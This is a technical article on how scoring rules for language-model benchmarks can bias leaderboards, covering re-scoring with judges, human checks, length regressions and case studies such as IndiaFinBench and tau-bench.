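A rule can also give every no-skill policy a score near zero and still unfairly favour some models that know the answers over others. Under substring match, a random city name almost never earns credit for a question about a capital. A model can exploit the rule by naming the two most likely cities, but this requires some knowledge of geography, so a list of no-skill policies would not include it.

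This test is even less likely to expose flaws in exact match, because empty, constant and random answers all fail on most factual questions. Subtracting the same baseline from both scores in the earlier example would leave the 13-point gap between single words and full sentences unchanged.

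## Scoring the same outputs under several rules

An evaluator can mark the same answers in more than one way to detect the bias that a no-skill test misses. If a model's 100 answers score 57 under exact match and 70 when people mark them, the 13-point difference comes from the scoring rule.

How a rule's errors are spread across models matters as much as how common they are. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. A scorer never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 2% of the first model's right answers and 15% of the second's. Their scores are 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% and 0.80 × 0.85 = 68.0%, a gap of 10.4 points between equally good models. If the scorer had rejected 8.5% of each model's right answers, both would have scored 73.2%, which understates their accuracy by the same amount. Averaged over the two models, the uneven scorer judges 93.2% of answers correctly, so an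 evaluator who checked only its overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

### The procedure for re-scoring

1. Save every output in full.
2. Score all the outputs under two or more rules.
3. Compare the rankings, with intervals.
4. Have people mark a sample of accepted and rejected answers from each model, without seeing the model's name or any rule's verdict.
5. Calculate each model's rates of false rejection and false acceptance.
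6. Test whether the errors follow the length or format of the answers.

Re-scoring can introduce its own errors, so it is worth first checking that the original rule reproduces the original scores. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-scored saved runs from τ²-bench with newer versions of the benchmark's grading program. Four sets of telecom runs lost 59 to 82 points because the program did not recognise the type of agent in those files. It therefore rebuilt the test environment without the simulated customer's tools, but still printed a score.

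The original scores may also be incomplete. On HAL's leaderboard for the τ-bench airline tasks, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than an agent written for the benchmark on the 41 tasks that involve the database. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without triggering it, so just 51% of that agent's runs were graded. The leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu applied the same rule to the ungraded runs, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, matching the benchmark-specific agent. Most of that gain came from tasks that require leaving the database unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%.

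### Comparing ranks and gaps

An evaluator can put intervals on the ranks by drawing a random sample of items with replacement, ranking the models on it under each rule, and repeating this thousands of times. The samples are usually as large as the benchmark, but samples of that size can give misleading rank probabilities when models are nearly tied, so Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use smaller ones in *SOTA or Luck?*. From the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they drew 5,000 samples of 268 tasks each. Two entries tied for first with a score of 79.2%, but the 80% interval for each ran from first place to sixth, and 13 of the 173 entries belonged to the top tier. If a second rule changed only the order of those 13, the change would be weak evidence that the two rules favour different models.

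Gaps between models are often more informative than ranks. For each item, let a₁ and a₂ be model A's marks under the two rules, and b₁ and b₂ be model B's. The average of

d = (a₂ − a₁) − (b₂ − b₁)

is the amount by which the change of rule moved A relative to B. Suppose that on 400 items, switching from exact match to a judge turns 60 of A's marks and 10 of B's from wrong to right, all on different items. The average of d is 50/400, or 12.5 points, with a standard error of 2.0. That is clear evidence that the rules treat the two models differently, even if their ranks stay the same.

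These intervals cover only the choice of items. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a benchmark of financial models built by agents, the top entry stayed first in 99.998% of 50,000 resamples. Without the 23 of 56 criteria that depended on a judge model, it stayed first in only 30.5%. The paper describes this as a test of dependence on the judge, not of correctness. That seems right, since the judged criteria may cover the parts of the work that matter most.

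Some rankings barely change when the scoring rule changes. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests how models change register when prompted, found the same top four models under every version of its formula that it tried. Weighting the components equally gave a Kendall correlation of 0.929 with the published ranking, which means that only one pair of the eight models swapped places. However, these versions only reweighted or dropped parts of the same score, which is a much smaller change than replacing string matching with a judge.

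### Checking accepted and rejected answers

When two rules disagree, people have to mark some of the answers to find out which rule is wrong. They should see answers that a rule accepted as well as ones it rejected. Reviewing only the rejections can raise a model's score but never lower it, which favours models with many wrongly rejected answers. Reviewers also need to mark some answers on which the rules agree, because both rules can make the same mistake.

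Suppose a rule accepts 700 of a model's 1,000 answers and rejects 300. Reviewers grade 100 answers from each group and find that 5 of the accepted ones are wrong and 40 of the rejected ones are right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Rejected | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

The estimated accuracy is 78.5%, with a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 70% under the rule. The false-rejection rate is 120/785, or 15%, and the false-acceptance rate is 35/215, or 16%. The false-rejection rate differs from the 40% found in the sample of rejections because its denominator is all right answers rather than all rejections.

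The evaluator repeats this for each model. Samples of 100 can detect a difference as large as 2% versus 15%, but not a difference of one or two percentage points.

### Testing for length and format

If the false-rejection rates differ, the next step is to find out why. One way is to take the answers that people marked right and fit a logistic regression for the chance, p, that the rule rejected each one:

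log(p/(1 − p)) = α + β × log(length) + a term for each task + a term for each model.

A positive β means the rule rejects correct answers more often when they are longer. The evaluator can add other features, such as whether the answer uses digits for numbers or includes its working.

Length often varies with subject, so without the task terms, an effect of formulas or subject matter could look like an effect of length. In the multiple-choice tests by Molfese and colleagues, patterns for extracting answers failed to find one in 11.3% of reasoned replies to science and maths questions, compared with 5.3% for humanities questions.

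The model terms are harder to justify. If one model always writes one word and another always writes a paragraph, the model terms absorb the whole difference between them, and β reflects only the variation in length within each model. A rule could then penalise the second model heavily for its length while β stayed near zero. Without the model terms, β can also reflect other differences between the models, and a regression on a dozen models can't reliably separate those from the effect of length.

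### Rewriting the same answer

A controlled experiment avoids this problem. The evaluator takes an answer, writes it in several forms and scores every version:

| Version | What changes | What a fair rule should do |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 crore | – | accept |
| nineteen thousand crore | digits become words | accept |
| The maximum dividend is 19,000 crore. | a full sentence | accept |
| 20,000 crore less 1,000 crore is 19,000 crore. | added working | accept |
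| The maximum dividend is 18,000 crore. | a wrong answer in a full sentence | reject |

The first four versions have the same content, so any difference in their marks comes from their form. Without the wrong version, a rule that accepted everything would pass the test. If a language model does the rewriting, people have to check that it hasn't corrected a mistake or introduced one.

Rewrites can also change a reply's content while keeping its form. Molfese and colleagues built the contradictory replies described earlier by having Gemini 1.5 Flash swap a reply's final answer but preserve its reasoning. They reviewed the results by hand and kept 1,000. The smaller of their two extraction models flagged only 0.6% of these as invalid, a smaller share than the larger model did.

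An experiment with rewrites measures how sensitive the rule is to the form of an answer, but the rule's effect on a leaderboard depends on how the models write. If a rule rejects 2% of right answers given as single words and 15% of those given as sentences, a model that uses sentences 60% of the time should lose about 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 15% = 9.8% of its right answers. The evaluator can compare that prediction with the false-rejection rate from the human check. If the observed rate is much higher, something other than sentence form is also causing rejections.

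### Errors that follow the method under test

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves when grading errors change the ranking of methods that estimate how unsure a language model is about its answers. The usual measure of these methods is ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A scoring rule decides which answers count as right, so its errors can affect the ROC-AUC.

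Let A be a method's true ROC-AUC, r the share of accepted answers that are right, and w the share of rejected answers that are wrong. If the rule's errors are independent of the method's uncertainty scores, the result in their proof simplifies to

measured ROC-AUC = 0.5 + (r + w − 1)(A − 0.5).

With r and w both at 0.9, methods with true values of 0.80 and 0.70 would have measured values of 0.74 and 0.66. The errors move both values towards 0.5, the value for guessing, but keep them in the right order as long as r + w is above 1. In a small sample, the errors also add noise, which can reverse the order of two close methods by chance but isn't biased towards either.

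The formula fails when the rule's errors depend on something the method also uses. Suppose a rule accepted every answer of up to five words and rejected every longer one. A method that used answer length as its uncertainty score would get a perfect 1 without any information about which answers were right. Collecting more answers would not correct this.

The experiments gave a similar result. They covered eight uncertainty methods, seven scoring methods, four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty methods when answers were scored by word overlap, but it ranked last when a judge model scored them. One common uncertainty method multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so its result falls with each extra token. Its correlation with length was −0.9, and it therefore gained from scoring rules that also favoured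 short answers.

Santilli and colleagues also had four people mark each of 450 answers. The table compares four scoring methods by their agreement with each person (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) and by the rank correlation of their scores with answer length.

| Scoring method | Agreement with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1, cut-off 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 | −0.6 |
| Share of the reference's words found, in order | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
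| AlignScore, a model trained to check consistency | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Judge model | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |
| Another person | 0.83–0.86 | – |

The prompt asked for a complete sentence, which is close to the worst case for token F1, so the first row would probably look better on a benchmark with one-word answers. All 450 answers also came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. But the proof does not depend on length. If a judge model shares a bias with the method under test, such as a bias against unusual words, its errors can skew the ranking too.

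The same reasoning applies to accuracy leaderboards, as in the example of the two models that are each right 80% of the time.

### IndiaFinBench

Pall carried out much of this procedure on IndiaFinBench, the source of the dividend example used earlier. It has 406 questions on Indian financial regulation, covering rules, calculations, dates and contradictions between documents. Twelve models answered them, and Pall scored the same answers in three ways:

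- String matching accepts an exact match, a close fuzzy match, or an answer with the same set of numbers as the reference. On yes-or-no questions it compares the first word.
- The judge, phi4-mini, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters from a family not under test. It marked the answers to 344 questions, and string matching marked the other 62, which were yes-or-no.
- The combined rule accepts an answer if either string matching or the judge accepts it. This is equivalent to having the judge review only the failures.

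The table gives accuracy in percent, with rank in brackets. Tied models share a place and the next place is skipped.

| Model | String matching | Judge | Either accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7 (1) | 89.7 (10) | 96.6 (8) |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5 (2) | 92.4 (7) | 97.3 (7) |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 83.7 (3) | 88.7 (11) | 98.0 (1) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.3 (4) | 94.3 (2) | 97.5 (4) |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5 (5) | 93.3 (5) | 97.8 (3) |
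| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8 (6) | 87.2 (12) | 94.1 (12) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 78.1 (7) | 93.6 (4) | 96.3 (10) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.1 (8) | 93.8 (3) | 97.5 (4) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.8 (9) | 93.1 (6) | 97.5 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 (10) | 94.8 (1) | 96.6 (8) |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 (11) | 91.4 (9) | 95.6 (11) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 75.1 (12) | 92.4 (7) | 98.0 (1) |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.273, as given earlier (p = 0.39), with an approximate 95% interval from −0.7 to 0.4. For models like these, the two rankings are therefore unlikely to agree closely, but the correlation could be anything from modestly positive to strongly negative.

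DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the model in the earlier example whose failures the judge mostly accepted (93 of 99), moved from last place to a tie for first when the judge reviewed only failures. That combined rule ignored the judge's verdicts on answers that string matching had accepted. The rates that Pall reports imply that the judge rejected about 23 of this model's, which is why it came only seventh by the judge alone. LLaMA 3.3 70B fell from third to eleventh under the judge because losing about 38 answers offset much of its gain of about 58. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 28 and lost 28, so its score stayed the same while most of the other models overtook it.

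String matching was looser than Pall's name for it, "strict", suggests. The paper gives "19,000 crore" and "Rs. 19,000 crore" as its example of a wrongly rejected answer, but they contain the same number, so by the description above they should match. More plausible examples are "50%" for "fifty per cent" and a correct answer whose working includes other numbers. The fuzzy stage can also accept wrong answers. "18,000 crore" scores above 0.9 against "19,000 crore", and the cut-off is 0.72, so some of the judge's rejections may have been correct.

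### How far to trust the IndiaFinBench result

The human check suggests that the judge was too lenient with DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Pall marked 174 failures on which phi4-mini disagreed with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and agreed with phi4-mini on 43.1% of them. Two acquaintances of Pall's marked 62 of these answers without seeing the models' names or any verdicts, and agreed with phi4-mini on 48.4% and 46.8%. Fourteen of the 174 answers came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Phi4-mini accepted ten of those, and Pall judged seven of the ten wrong. Removing those seven from the combined score would lower the model from joint first to joint ninth, though a similar correction would lower other models too.

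This check apparently included no answers that string matching had accepted and phi4-mini had rejected, because the second judge had reviewed only failures. No one checked whether LLaMA 3.3 70B should have lost its 38 answers.

Phi4-mini's verdicts also depended on the wording of its instructions. The original instructions allowed a rounding error of 1%, and Pall repeated the test with a limit of 0.1% and with no rounding allowed. The correlation with string matching stayed weak, between −0.32 and −0.13. But eleven of the twelve models scored lower with the 1% allowance than with none, and LLaMA 3.3 70B scored 88.7% with it and 94.3% without. A consistent judge would accept at least as many answers under a looser limit, so part of the judge's ranking reflects its inconsistency.

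Pall found that length did not predict the judge's approval after adjustment for task and model. This is fairly weak evidence against the simple explanation that string matching penalizes wordy answers and the judge then accepts them. The paper gives no coefficients, so it is hard to tell a small effect from none, and the adjustment for model would hide a penalty on models that are always wordy. The software also cut the saved answers at 200 to 500 characters, and 13.4% of the judged answers reached that limit, which may have hidden some differences in length.

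The models' reply limits also differed, ranging from 200 to 2,048 tokens, with no limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Pall ran eleven of the models again with a limit of 512, the string-matching scores of ten changed by at most 4.2 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had come last under string matching in the first run, rose from 75.1% to 85.7%, placing it second of the eleven. It had the highest limit in the first run, so a lack of tokens does not explain its low score there. The company serving the model may have changed how it ran the model, since some of the new answers were terser.

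The questions also told the models apart less well than their number suggests, because all twelve models got the same mark under string matching on 148 of the 406. The study is good evidence that two reasonable rules can produce unrelated rankings of the same answers, but much weaker evidence about which of these models a rule treats unfairly.

### When a change in ranking is not bias

Two rules can also rank models differently because they measure different things, or because the models are too close to separate. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* contains examples of both. In it, 14 models answered 294 questions twice, and five different models came first across ten ways of reading the results. The table shows six of the ten. "Both runs" means a model had to be right both times.

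| Reading | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| First run | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, 249/294 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7 Plus, 248/294 |
| Second run | Claude Opus 5, 252/294 | four models, 244/294 |
| Both runs | Claude Opus 5, 245/294 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 244/294 |
| Both runs, cut-off replies dropped | Qwen3.7 Plus, 238/280 | Claude Opus 5, 245/291 |
| Both runs, unreadable replies dropped | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 244/288 | Claude Opus 5, 245/293 |
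| Both runs, English only | GPT-5.6 Sol, 82/98 | Claude Opus 5, 81/98 |

Requiring two right answers rewards consistency. Dropping cut-off replies changes the questions on which each model is scored, so Qwen3.7 Plus leads despite having seven fewer right answers than Claude Opus 5. The English-only reading changes the questions but not the rule. None of these changes in leader is evidence that a rule treats equally useful answers differently.

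The margins are also tiny, with a tie for first place or a lead of one question in five of the ten readings. Running the same models again with the same settings changed 5.37% of the 4,116 marks. Many of those changes cancelled out, so a total is likely to move less than that figure suggests, but Grok 4.6 still gained nine questions between runs and Claude Opus 5 gained three. The paper concludes that the choice of rule determined which model came first among several too close to separate, and that it has no evidence that any rule is systematically unfair to particular models.

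The way a rule weights items can also change rankings substantially. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* reports that the ten worst of 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a submission's score on SWE-fficiency. Limiting the penalty for very slow results changed the rank of six of the eight submissions and reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs. The original weighting may suit a company that cannot tolerate a single severe slowdown, but it is less useful for one that wants to know which agent usually produces the fastest code, because a few failures outweigh hundreds of ordinary results.
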